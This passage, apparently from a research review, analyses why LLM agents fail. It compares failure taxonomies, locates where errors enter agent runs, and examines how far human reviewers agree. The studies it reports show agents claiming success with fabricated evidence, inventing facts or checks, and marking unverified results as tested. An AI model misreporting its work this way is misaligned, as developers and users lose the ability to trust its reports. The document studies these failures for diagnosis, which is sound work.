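Reviewers of agent failures start with better evidence than a hospital team because the trace gives them a timeline that nobody has to reconstruct from memory. The trace can still be incomplete. Mui and colleagues warn that the system prompt, the logs and the source of the data may be unavailable when a vendor controls the tool, and they advise hospitals to record such a gap as a weakness in itself. Agent reviews also have no real equivalent to interviews. A nurse can remember a distraction that isn't in any record, whereas a model asked about a finished run mostly produces a new explanation from the same trace.

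The larger advantage is that developers can restart an agent from a recorded step, or repeat the whole task after a repair, whereas a hospital cannot return a patient to the moment before the wrong lens went in. Developers can therefore answer the fourth question of Wu and colleagues directly, although they need more than one attempt because runs vary. If agents answer the film question correctly 60 percent of the time without a repair, a single success afterward is weak evidence that the repair worked. Five successes in a row would still occur without it in about 8 percent of sets of five runs (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08).

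Model updates reduce this advantage. Mui and colleagues point out that vendors can update AI systems, and that failures may depend on hidden instructions or settings and are sometimes difficult to reproduce. A replay with a newer model tests a different agent from the one that failed. A repair such as an instruction that stops one version from misreading tables could also be unnecessary or have side effects in the next version, while the automatic dose check would remain useful in both. A developer therefore needs to store the model version, settings and system prompt with every failed run, and to repeat the old failures as tests after each update.

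## Kinds of agent failure found by reading traces

Researchers who study AI agents have drawn up failure taxonomies, which are fixed lists of defined categories that reviewers apply to failed runs. Developers can then count how often each kind of failure occurs. If agents misread a tool's output in 40 of 100 failed runs, better handling of tool output is a sensible first repair. The counts help developers choose a repair only if the categories describe what went wrong, but many published categories describe how the failure looked.

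### How researchers built the lists

Several groups used grounded theory, a method from qualitative research in which readers start without categories. They write a short note on each problem they see in a trace, then compare the notes across traces and merge similar ones. They stop when more traces add nothing new.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, read traces to build MAST, a list of failure modes that many later studies use or cite. Six experts each spent more than 20 hours on 150 traces, which averaged over 15,000 lines. The traces came from five systems in which teams of agents write programs or solve mathematics problems. Three annotators then labelled traces in batches of five and revised the definitions after each batch until they agreed. The final list has 14 failure modes in three categories: system design issues, misalignment between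 agents, and task verification.

OpenAI's o1 model then used the list to label 1,642 traces from seven systems. System design issues made up 44 percent of the labels, misalignment 32 percent and verification 24 percent. The most common modes were repeating finished steps (15.7 percent), acting against stated reasoning (13.2 percent), not recognising when to stop (12.4 percent) and disobeying the task specification (11.8 percent). These figures are dated, because the agents ran on models from early 2025 or before, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A little under half of the traces also come from small programming tasks, such as writing a Sudoku game.

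Barke and colleagues also derived the nine categories of AgentRx from traces, but they counted only one failure per run. Three annotators read the traces and labelled each run by its critical failure step. The first release had 115 runs and the current version has 170. Of the 170, 39 come from τ-bench, where an agent serves a shop's simulated customers, 42 from Flash, a system that handles cloud incidents, and 44 from Magentic-One. The other 45 are a mixed sample from MAST and Who&When, which the annotators labelled after settling the definitions, to test whether the categories apply to other datasets. Misinterpretation of tool output is the largest category, with about 52 runs, followed by failure to follow instructions or the plan, with about 41.

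*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) justifies its error categories mainly with earlier research on language models, such as work on hallucination and tool use. Four annotators with a background in software engineering applied the categories to 148 traces and marked every error they found, 841 in total, or 5.68 per trace. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 353 of these, or 42 percent. Errors in the surrounding system, such as a failed call to an outside service, were rare but often left the agent unable to continue. The agents ran on o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these counts also describe older agents.

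Some lists group failures by the part of the agent or the phase of its work. The AgentErrorTaxonomy in *AgentDebug* has five groups: memory, reflection, planning, action and system-level operations. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) sorted 104 failures from 204 runs into task planning, task execution and response generation. In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues instead grouped failures by the skill the agent lacked, such as self-correction or keeping track of the current state. They analysed about 10,000 runs by seven models, including some from 2026.

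*Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives each error two labels, one for the stage at which it arose and one for its mechanism, meaning how it arose. Most lists give only one label. The paper covers 270 failed runs of agents that work from images, 163 in simulated physical environments and 107 on computer screens. Two annotators independently labelled the earliest error that contributed to each failure, then settled their differences with the help of a model's review.

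In one of these runs, an agent was filling in a reimbursement form. At step 26 it misread grade B on a worksheet as grade A. As a result, it applied an allowance of 100 percent instead of 80 percent at step 75 and entered an inflated amount at step 83. The error's stage is "representation", because the agent described the worksheet incorrectly, and its mechanism is "misinterpretation". If the agent had read the grade correctly but assigned it to the wrong part of the trip, the stage would be the same but the mechanism would be "wrong association".

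Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, read bug reports instead of traces. They collected 13,602 closed issues and accepted code changes from 40 repositories of agent software, sampled 385 of them and derived 34 types of fault. In a survey of 145 practitioners, 83.8 percent said the list covered the faults they had encountered. Bug reports reveal problems that are hard to see in a trace, such as a library that will not install. They probably miss most bad decisions by the model, because an agent that misreads a table leaves no faulty line of code to correct.

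A modest sample is enough to find the broad kinds of failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested this by drawing random samples from 3,211 labeled failed runs and checking which labels appeared. Fifty traces contained all the broad categories and 81 percent of the 26 detailed labels, but even samples of 2,000 traces did not always contain all 26. A list built from 150 traces may therefore lack rare failures, and experience with TRAIL suggests that some of these are serious.

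### Fitting the categories to the four stages

The table groups the main categories from five lists by where the fault occurs. The first four rows are the stages, and the rest hold categories that don't fit a stage. A dash means the list has no such category.

| Place of the fault | MAST | TRAIL | AgentErrorTaxonomy | AgentRx | Fine-MFA (stages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Failing to ask for clarification | Poor information retrieval | – | Under-specified user intent (in part) | Observation |
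| Reasoning | Reasoning–action mismatch | Hallucination; misinterpreted tool output | – | Misinterpreted tool output; invented information | Representation; reasoning |
| Planning | Disobeying the task or role; repeating steps; derailment | Misidentified problem; wrong tool; goal deviation; ignored instructions; repeated calls | Planning | Intent–plan misalignment; not following the plan | Reasoning |
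| Tool execution | – | Formatting errors; errors from outside services | Action | Invalid invocation; system failure | Action |
| Memory | Lost history; conversation reset | Context handling failures | Memory | – | Internal state |
| Coordination | Withheld information; ignored input | Task orchestration errors | – | – | – |
| Verification | Missing, incomplete or incorrect verification | – | Reflection | – | Verification |
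| Stopping | Premature termination; not recognising when to stop | – | – | – | Verification |
| The task itself | – | – | – | Under-specified user intent (in part); intent not supported | – |
| Infrastructure | – | Setup errors; exhausted resources; timeouts | System | Guardrails triggered | – |

Some placements are debatable. Fine-MFA's "reasoning" covers drawing conclusions, planning and choosing actions, so it belongs in two rows. MAST's "reasoning–action mismatch" describes an agent that thinks one thing and does another, which could equally be classed as an action error.

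Memory failures are hard to classify because the agent once had the information but later failed to use it. If the fact is still in the model's input and the model overlooks it, the fault is in reasoning. If the harness cut the fact from the input to save space, better reasoning would not help, and the harness has to change.

Coordination failures occur between agents. Cemri and colleagues describe a team in which a supervisor tried to log in to a phone service through a specialist, the Phone Agent. The Phone Agent had the required username format but did not pass it on. The supervisor did not request it, and the logins kept failing. This looks like an information-gathering fault if one reviews only the supervisor, but the team already had the information, and either agent could have prevented the failure.

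The kinds of coordination failure also depend on how the team works. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that keep private information and serve different people, whereas the teams used to build MAST share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of the failures it finds, such as "undiscovered capability", have no counterpart in MAST. The paper omits MAST's lost history, conversation resets and repeated steps because it treats them as failures of a shared process. Those three modes account for about 21 percent of MAST's labels.

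Most developers would want verification failures counted together, since the remedy for all of them is a better check. They could instead be split between the existing stages, with a missing check counted as a planning failure and a careless one as a reasoning failure. In one verification failure, ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company, produced a chess program that passed its review because the code compiled. The program still had bugs, because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess.

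Stopping too early or too late is hard to classify because either the agent or the harness may have made the decision. An agent can wrongly conclude that it has finished, which is a reasoning fault, or it can run out of steps. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoid this choice by putting early stops, missed stops and loops in a separate dimension called control flow.

A faulty task description is not an agent's error, but reviewers can blame the description too readily. ChatDev was asked for a Wordle game with a new five-letter word each day, and its program used a fixed list of words, which the request had not ruled out. Cemri and colleagues then tried a clearer request that forbade a fixed word bank, but ChatDev again produced a fixed list, along with new errors. The vague wording was therefore not enough to explain the failure.

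Infrastructure faults are the most common in the bug reports that Shah and colleagues studied. They assign 155 faults to infrastructure and reliability, 86 to reasoning and control, 67 to context and memory, and 62 to tools and integration. (These add up to 370, not 385.) The last three categories mostly contain defects in ordinary code, although their names resemble the stages. For example, one fault under reasoning and control is a wrong file path in a model's configuration, which stopped the program from loading a template.

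### Labels for symptoms and labels for causes

Suppose a checking agent in the film run from Who&When had approved the answer "five" at step 18. A reviewer using MAST could label the run "incorrect verification". A reviewer using AgentRx would look for the critical failure, find the miscounted ranking at step 16 and choose "misinterpretation of tool output". Both labels would be accurate, but the checker only let the error through. A developer who improved the checker in response to the first label would still have an Assistant that misreads tables.

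The main difficulty in using lists of failure types is that the same visible behaviour can have several causes. MAST mostly describes behaviour that a reader can see in the trace, such as an agent repeating a step or ending a conversation early, but its category names suggest causes. For instance, "system design issues" includes disobeying the task specification, which might come from a badly designed workflow, a poor prompt or a weak model. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that when an agent lacks a piece of information, another agent may have withheld it, the agent may have ignored it, or the system may have lost it.

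*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) shows that some of these labels are only weakly associated with failure. It applied MAST to both failed and successful runs of agents that carry out investigations. With the model Gemini-3-Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones. Two other models showed a gap in the same direction. Step repetition appeared in 71 percent of failed runs and 59 percent of successful ones, so it may often be a normal part of searching. Step repetition is also the most frequent mode in MAST's own counts, so those counts may include behavior that did not contribute to failure.

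The large gap for incorrect verification does not prove that poor checking causes failures either. An agent that checks a wrong answer and then submits it has verified incorrectly almost by definition, so the label will be more common in failed runs whatever caused the wrong answer.

Shah and colleagues offer the clearest evidence on how well a symptom predicts a cause, because they coded the two separately. They found 12 kinds of symptom and 12 root causes, and calculated how often each pair occurred together. When a software library failed to install, the cause was nearly always "dependency drift", meaning that outside software had changed and was no longer compatible (26 of 28 cases). "Agent behaviour anomalies", such as repeated reasoning steps or an agent stepping out of its role, are the symptoms most like those in MAST, and they were much less informative. Their most common cause,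 the complexity of managing the agent's state, accounted for only half of these cases (12 of 24). That is still well above its 14 percent share of all causes, so the symptom is a useful hint.

A cause label can also end up on a symptom. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned the rest of the work around it. At step 51 a content filter interrupted the run. The annotators labelled the failure "invention of new information", but Barke and colleagues' diagnostic program labelled it "guardrails triggered" because the filter's message was the most conspicuous fault in the trace. In other runs the filter may be the real cause, and the annotators chose "guardrails triggered" for 9 of the 44 Magentic-One runs.

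Fine-MFA's two labels reduce the confusion because a reviewer must locate the earliest consequential error before classifying it. But "misinterpretation" does not explain why the model read a B as an A. The screenshot may have been too small, or the model may be poor at reading tables. A developer can tell from such a label which step to examine, but not from the label alone how to fix the error.

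### How often each stage gets the blame

The next table regroups the published percentages from AgentRx and MAST by stage, using the mapping above. "Under-specified user intent" counts as information gathering, and "none of the four" covers memory, coordination, verification, stopping, the task itself and infrastructure.

| Place of the fault | AgentRx: τ-bench | AgentRx: Flash | AgentRx: Magentic-One | AgentRx: mixed sample | MAST |
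|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | 33 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Reasoning | 23 | 43 | 43 | 51 | 13 |
| Planning | 36 | 24 | 27 | 40 | 36 |
| Tool execution | 3 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| None of the four | 5 | 0 | 27 | 4 | 44 |

(The shares for the mixed sample add up to less than 100 because the published figures leave one run without a category.)

Reasoning is the largest group in three of the four AgentRx columns, and Zhao and colleagues also found that most errors in their runs arose in the reasoning and action stages. In MAST, reasoning ranks third, far behind planning and the failures outside the four stages. Averaging these results would be a mistake for several reasons.

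First, failures at a stage can't be counted under a list that has no category for them. MAST has no label for a malformed or failed tool call, so its count for those is zero. When Barke and colleagues ran their program on 1,022 MAST traces, 7.6 percent received a label with no counterpart in MAST. AgentRx has no label for a poor search. The agents in Magentic-One spend much of their time searching the web, so poor searches probably caused at least one of the 44 failures. Reviewers had to put any such failure in another category.

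Studies also draw the boundaries between categories differently. TRAIL counts formatting errors as reasoning errors, whereas AgentRx classes a badly formatted tool call as an "invalid invocation", which belongs to tool execution. Since formatting and instruction errors make up 42 percent of TRAIL's total, this decision could change which stage has the most errors. Matching categories by name is unreliable because the names change from study to study. *AgentAtlas* (2026) adopts AgentRx's nine categories with what it calls minor updates in wording, but its list includes "recovery failure", which doesn't match the meaning of any of the nine.

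The studies also count different things. AgentRx and Fine-MFA count one error per run, TRAIL counts every error, and Shah and colleagues count bug reports. MAST's 14 percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all labels, and one run can have several. MAST's collection also seems to include successful runs, because for some systems it has one trace for every problem in the test set. These choices can change the results considerably. If an agent makes nine formatting errors, repairs them all, and then fails because it misreads a table, formatting accounts for 90 percent of the errors under TRAIL's rule, while AgentRx's rule counts only the misreading. The gap is also large in real runs. In the 44 Magentic-One runs, Barke and colleagues' annotators marked 295 failures, of which only 44 were critical.

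The task strongly affects which failures appear, even when the annotators and rules stay the same. Under-specified user intent accounts for a third of the τ-bench failures and none of those in Magentic-One. A shop customer may leave out an order number, while a GAIA question is meant to be complete. Failure rates also differ between studies. "Misinterpretation of tool output" is the largest category for Magentic-One, at 34 percent, but misread tool output is among the rarest labels in the 3,211 runs of *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*.

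Experimenters can also influence the errors they later count. For the programming part of TRAIL, Deshpande and colleagues added limits on output length and prompts that forced the agent to explore, to provoke more errors. These additions gave the agent more instructions to break, which may have raised the share of instruction errors in those traces.

The kinds of failure also vary with the model and the team design. In MetaGPT, another simulated software company, Cemri and colleagues found 39 percent fewer system design failures with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. MetaGPT had at least 60 percent fewer failures of design and coordination than ChatDev on the same programming tasks, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. *MAESTRO* (2026) likewise found a distinct pattern of failures for each model, and its judge models assigned different categories even when given the same answers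 and definitions.

MAST's failure shares changed between versions of the study. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites the earlier shares as 41.77 percent for "specification issues", 36.94 percent for misalignment and 21.30 percent for verification, based on just over 200 traces. The later version of MAST has many more traces, a new name for the first category, and a misalignment share almost five percentage points lower.

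Another problem is the age of the models. GPT-4o also produced the τ-bench failures in AgentRx, so most of the detailed counts describe agents from 2024 and 2025. The categories will probably stay accurate longer than the shares, since a newer model can still misread a table or stop too early, but less often or on harder tasks. To find out which stage fails most in a current agent, a developer needs to label a sample of that agent's runs, using one rule for what to count. Sampling results from the communication study suggest that about 50 failed runs would reveal the main categories, but estimating their shares precisely would take more.

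## When errors enter a run and when they show

Counts of failure types mostly omit timing. A reviewer needs to know how many steps usually separate an error from its first visible sign, because this delay determines how far back to read and whether the agent could still have saved the run when the sign appeared. Two 2026 studies measure the delay. Zhao and colleagues followed coding agents from the decisive error to the first sign of trouble, and Wang and colleagues traced the failures of agent teams back to their origins.

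### From the decisive error to the first visible sign

Zhao and colleagues used Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal. Automatic tests check only the final state of the machine. The researchers paired seven models with three harnesses, for 21 combinations and 3,843 completed runs. To compare the combinations on the same tasks, they kept 89 tasks, which left 1,794 runs, of which 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed each failed run and settled the labels. Both reviewers started from the same draft, so they may have accepted some of the same mistakes.

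| Moment in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Point of no return | about 12 |
| First visible sign of failure | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

Subtracting these medians overstates how long a run typically stays recoverable after the decisive error. The median decisive error and the median point of no return are five steps apart in the table, but the median gap within a run is one step. There was no gap in 39 percent of failed runs, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. The median for the first visible sign covers only the runs that showed one.

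In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's folder failed without an error message. A successful move also prints nothing, so the agent assumed it was in the right place. By step 6 it had committed to building the site in the wrong folder. At step 23 it tried to save its work to the repository and got an error message that there was no repository there. A reviewer who started from this message would be 21 steps past the failed command that caused it.

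The example also shows how much the point of no return depends on the agent. In principle, the agent could have moved its files to the right folder long after step 6. Zhao and colleagues chose step 6 because this agent never reconsidered its assumption. Another agent might have recovered from the same position.

### What triggers the decisive error

Zhao and colleagues attribute 58 percent of decisive errors to misused information, meaning the agent ignored, forgot or misread something, or acted without checking. Another 33 percent came from a lack of knowledge or ability, and 9 percent from obstacles in the environment. The most common single trigger, at 31 percent, was a false premise (an unverified assumption about the task or the machine). Misused information was the largest group for all 21 combinations, with shares from 44 to 80 percent. The models date from 2025 and include GPT-5,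 Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the shares may differ for current agents.

In one example of a false premise, Gemini had to create a shared folder. It tried to use `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, but `sudo` was not installed. Gemini concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder, and eventually created it in the wrong place. Its second attempt had already disproved this conclusion. That command created the folder without `sudo` and then used `sudo` for something else. The shell runs the second part of such a command only if the first part succeeds, so the error about `sudo` meant that the folder existed.

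This is a reasoning fault, because the evidence was in the agent's input. The website run also began with a false premise, but that was an information-gathering fault, because the agent had never checked which folder it was in. A developer would have to sort the false premises by cause before choosing a repair.

Zhao and colleagues report a decisive error for every failed run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, which covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, found no single turning point in about 43 percent of failed runs. Most runs in both studies came from Terminal-Bench, so the tasks alone probably don't explain the gap. Annotators in the second study could say that a run contained no mistake, and they counted a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from any path to a solution.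 Annotators who must choose a decisive error will usually find one, even when a run deteriorates gradually.

The same study shows that errors cluster. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 percent. This is partly because one error causes the next, as when an agent writes page after page in the wrong folder. But hard tasks also produce more errors throughout, and an agent that repeats a failed command adds a second wrong step without a new cause.

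### What agents do after the point of no return

Only 18 percent of the failed coding runs stopped soon after the point of no return. Zhao and colleagues classified each run by the activity that took up most of its remaining steps:

| Main activity | Share of failed runs (%) | Share of all wasted steps (%) | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up | 18 | 4 | 2 |
| Repairing the wrong problem | 24 | 39 | 21 |
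| Repeating the same approach | 15 | 29 | 17 |
| Running checks that cannot change the outcome | 28 | 15 | 9 |
| Claiming success with fabricated evidence | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem wastes the most steps. It also makes a run harder to review, because the trace fills with sensible-looking repairs to something that was never broken. Fabricated success can hide the failure altogether. It appeared in 26 percent of failed runs, including runs where another activity took up more steps. In 84 percent of these cases, it began at or after the point of no return. The fabrication was therefore usually a consequence of the failure, and a reviewer who labelled it as the cause would place the error too late in the run.

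The extra steps also distort measures of an error's relative position. A decisive error at step 7 is halfway through the run if the agent stops at step 14, but only a fifth of the way through if the agent then spends 21 more steps repairing the wrong thing. Step numbers are therefore a more reliable measure of how early errors enter than shares of a run.

Lost runs are hard to detect while they are still going. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of 600 runs, half of which failed, and asked whether each run had already passed the point of no return. When the model said yes, it was right 82 percent of the time, but it missed most of the lost runs. It found 18.2 percent of them when given only the task's name and 28.8 percent when also given the task's main requirements. For runs in which the agent had ignored a requirement, knowing the requirements raised the detection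 rate from 3 to 22 percent. An observer who knows exactly what the task demands can therefore see some failures that other observers would miss. Even so, the model flagged fewer than 9 percent of failures before the point of no return.

### Where errors enter in teams of agents

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. Of these, 88 came from Who&When (29 by Magentic-One and 59 by CaptainAgent teams), and 7 came from the traces that human annotators had labelled for MAST. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and completed a 38-field form. It had to link every step it named to a specific place in the trace, so readers can check the records. Wang and colleagues did not measure agreement with human annotators, and they expect that a human check would change some labels, especially those for the kind of error.

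The median origin was 18 percent of the way through the run. In 40 of the 95 runs (42 percent), the origin was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In 25 (26 percent), it was a fabrication, where an agent stated a fact it had never obtained, claimed a check it had never carried out, or passed a made-up value to a tool. One agent, for instance, supplied the placeholder text "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" as if it were a real access key. Failures in another 10 runs began with misread or dropped observations, and those in the remaining 20 began with faulty handoffs between agents, defective task descriptions, or problems with tools and outside systems.

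These averages combine two very different kinds of team. The failure began with a fabrication in 39 percent of the CaptainAgent runs but only 7 percent of the Magentic-One runs. A fifth of the CaptainAgent runs went wrong before the specialists started, because the manager had given them a garbled or substituted version of the question. Better searching or reasoning by the specialists could not have fixed these runs.

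The delay between origin and symptom depends heavily on what counts as the end of the interval:

| Study | Interval measured | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Decisive error to first visible sign | About 9 steps, between the two medians |
| Wang and colleagues | Origin to final faulty output, or to the end of the run | Median 5.5 steps, or 0.67 of the run |
| *LongRCA Bench* | Earliest uncorrected decisive error to the end of the run | Median 48 steps |

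In Wang and colleagues' data, the short CaptainAgent runs lower the median delay between when an error enters a run and when it shows. The median was 5 steps in those runs and 18 in the Magentic-One runs, and the longest delay was 126 steps. The delay also varied somewhat with the kind of error. Fabrications reached the final output after a median of 5 steps and misread observations after 8.5, perhaps because agents tend to report an invented fact soon after inventing it but carry a misreading into further work.

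The runs in *LongRCA Bench* are much longer, averaging 156 steps. In one travel-planning run, an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. A later check corrected a separate mistake in the food and activity budget but left the hotel total unchanged. *LongRCA Bench* cautions that its 48-step figure measures how much activity followed the error, and that the failure may have become visible earlier.

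### Origins before and after the human label

In 37 of 88 Who&When runs, the error originated before the step that humans labelled as the failure, usually in a plan or fact sheet. Either step can be a correct answer, because correcting the later action might make the run succeed even though the wrong assumption came first. But a developer who changes only the agent that took that action leaves the faulty plan in place for the next agent to follow.

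The disagreements in the 11 runs with a later origin are more serious, because repairing the labelled step would usually address a problem that the team had already solved.

The human label is meant to mark the step whose correction would have avoided the failure, whereas the model was instructed to find the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. An origin before the human-labelled step can therefore fit both definitions, so the imbalance between 37 and 11 doesn't show that the human annotators were generally too late. Longer runs gave more room for disagreement. The two labels were within one step of each other in 66 percent of the CaptainAgent runs and 45 percent of the Magentic-One runs.

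### Evidence that no agent used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72 percent), the trace contained something that contradicted the error before the final output appeared. In 32 of these, the contradiction was there before the agent even made the error. Wang and colleagues recorded what happened to this evidence:

| What happened to the evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| It reached an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it | 41 |
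| An agent acknowledged it and continued unchanged | 19 |

The second and third rows account for 60 of the 68 runs (88 percent). In one of those runs, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

A run by HyperAgent, a team of coding agents, shows how evidence can get lost in a handoff. The team had to repair a plotting library's slider, which blocked input to other controls. One agent ran a test that opened a window and needed a person to move the slider, so the only output was a message about fonts. The agent described the test steps, wrote that the problem "has been resolved", and ended its report by saying that the output was just an example. The planning agent then stated that the solution had passed testing and ended the task. The report contained enough information to reject the test, but the planner kept its conclusion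 and left out the remark that the output was just an example.

The figure of 72 percent comes only from failed runs, and annotators can recognise a contradiction in the trace more easily when they know the run failed. Successful runs may contain many such contradictions too. In the coding study by Zhao and colleagues, agents received a visible error signal in 74 percent of successful runs and 72 percent of failed ones. They responded to at least one signal in 92 percent of successful runs, but did so before the point of no return in only 37 percent of failed ones. This suggests that responding to error signals matters more than receiving them, although the comparison favours successful runs, which have no point of no return and so gave agents the whole run to respond.

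Noticing an error is also not enough to correct it. In 29 of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a problem was flagged, most often by the erring agent or its orchestrator. A response followed in 34 runs, including some without a clear flag, but none of the responses fully removed the error. Typically, the orchestrator noticed that the team was repeating itself and changed the next action, but kept the belief that had caused the loop. The absence of full corrections is largely due to the sample, which contained only failed runs. If a response had removed the error, the run would probably have succeeded and been excluded. Zhao and colleagues found that agents recovered from at least one error in 71 percent of successful runs.

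Whether noticing a mistake helps also depends on the feedback the environment provides. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76 percent of cases and still solved the task 72 percent of the time, because tests could reveal the mistake and confirm the repair. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19 percent of their tasks.

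When an agent never notices its mistake, its final steps often look correct. In that study, annotators labelled the last step correct in 84.1 percent of the failed software and computer-use runs. A reviewer who reads only the final steps can miss signs of the error that may have appeared earlier. Shen and colleagues looked for explicit signals, such as a failing test, at any point after a coding agent's first edit, and found at least one in 40 of 47 failed runs.

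### One symptom label with five kinds of origin

Wang and colleagues also had their annotator apply the MAST labels to the same runs. "Incorrect verification" fitted 44 of them. In each of these runs a check let an error through, but the errors had five kinds of origin, and a check that catches one kind may do nothing about another:

| Origin | Runs | What the checker would have needed to examine |
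|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 16 | The decision itself, using evidence or a method that the first agent did not use |
| Fabrication | 16 | Whether the claimed fact or result has a source |
| Corrupted handoff | 6 | Whether the team is working on the user's actual question |
| Misread observation | 4 | The original page, file or tool output |
| Defective task description | 2 | Whether the description was sound in the first place |

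The misread ranking in the film run belongs in the fourth row. A checker that recounted the films in the Assistant's faulty list would get five again, and would find the sixth only by reopening the ranking table. In a run with a corrupted handoff, even a checker that opened every source could confirm a correct answer to a question that differs from the original.

Other MAST labels were just as unspecific. Each of the ten common labels covered several kinds of origin, and the annotator gave each run an average of 2.9 labels. Some of this variety may be noise, since one language model assigned both the MAST labels and the kinds of origin, and the kinds of origin were the hardest part of the protocol. But even if a few runs moved to another row, a developer could not tell from "incorrect verification" alone what a better check should examine.

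### When the harness produces the answer

The crashes in the Magentic-One runs are a different problem, because no agent made the last error. *Magentic-One* (2024) explains that the team's orchestrator uses two written ledgers to track progress and decide which agent acts next. While annotating the runs, Wang and colleagues repeatedly found that the model provider's content filter had rejected the orchestrator's request to update its progress ledger. Each time, the orchestrator crashed, so nothing could choose the next agent. The experiment's script then printed a line marked as the final answer, although no agent had produced one.

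A text search of all 184 runs in Who&When found 26 crashes, all among the 58 Magentic-One runs. In the 25 runs where the script supplied an answer, human annotators blamed the orchestrator in only 4 and another agent, mostly the web surfer, in 21. These counts come from a fixed text search, so they don't depend on the language model that annotated the origins.

The search can't show whether the agents would have succeeded without the crashes. Many were probably already failing, and in 8 of the 95 annotated runs Wang and colleagues recorded a harness fault as a second cause after an earlier error. If a developer fixed only the web surfer's mistake, the run would still fail if the filter rejected the orchestrator's next request. Fixing only the crash might let the run finish with a wrong answer caused by that mistake. The crashes also affect tests of attribution methods, because a method can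 score well on these runs by blaming the web surfer without detecting that a crash ended the run.

Most other collections avoid the problem by removing such runs. *LongRCA Bench* excludes infrastructure failures. Zhao and colleagues planned 5,040 runs, but 1,197 (24 percent) ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of the infrastructure or the harness. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which also uses Terminal-Bench, filtered out about 27 percent of its attempts for similar reasons. Removing these runs makes sense in a study of agents' decisions, but as a result, the 9 percent of decisive errors that Zhao and colleagues assign to the environment greatly understates how often something other than the agent ends a developer's run.

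Such a filter works only if the harness records the crash as a crash. In *Mingbird* (2026), a study of harnesses for small models that run on a user's own computer, one harness lost its connection to the model in 8 runs and recorded all of them as completed. A filter relying on that record would have kept the 8 runs and treated them as wrong answers from the model.

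## How far reviewers agree

Every count of failure causes depends on someone's judgement of which step was at fault. If two competent reviewers often choose different steps in the same runs, a count based on one reviewer's labels partly reflects that reviewer's habits. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades by giving several doctors the same cases.

### Doctors judging the same cases

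*Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996) compares 7,533 pairs of reviews by 127 physicians, who independently reviewed patient records from 51 hospitals in New York State. The physicians followed guidelines but gave their own opinion on whether medical care had at least partly caused an injury. In 757 cases (10 percent), both found such an adverse event. Extreme disagreement, where one saw an adverse event and the other clearly did not, was more common, at 971 cases (12.9 percent). In the remaining 77 percent, both saw no adverse event or their opinions differed less. A simple percentage of agreement would therefore look high, mainly because most cases were easy.

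The physicians also had very different thresholds. Even after standardisation, the share of cases in which a reviewer found at least slight evidence of an adverse event ranged from 9.9 to 43.7 percent. Agreement was highest for wound infections and lowest for failures to diagnose or treat. An infection leaves evidence in the record, but a reviewer who alleges a missed diagnosis has to say what the doctor should have thought of. Reviewers of agent runs face the same difficulty when the fault is a search that the agent never made.

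Reviewers agree even less when they judge fault. Three sets of reviews of 500 hospital records from Utah and Colorado gave kappas of 0.40 to 0.41 for adverse events, but only 0.19 to 0.23 for negligent adverse events. Structured review methods don't eliminate the disagreement. *Reliability of medical audit in quality assessment of medical care* reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.2 to 0.6 for heart patients at an American teaching hospital, depending on the question and on the patient's diagnosis and treatment.

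In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthesiologists reviewed 48 reports and agreed on the quality of care and the presence of human error, with a p-value below 0.0001. Their agreement was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not have been high, because with so many ratings even a low kappa can produce a tiny p-value.

Reviewers can disagree about individual cases and still reach similar totals. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer (2001) had doctors review 111 deaths at seven Veterans Affairs hospitals. According to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*, the doctors judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7 percent of the deaths, but rated only 6 percent as probably or definitely preventable. The doctors did not all agree. A commentary in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) newsletter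 (2001) suggested that many of the reviewers may have wanted to show that hospitals were safer than the public believed. It also noted that their 6 percent was close to the 8 percent in the earlier Medical Practice Study.

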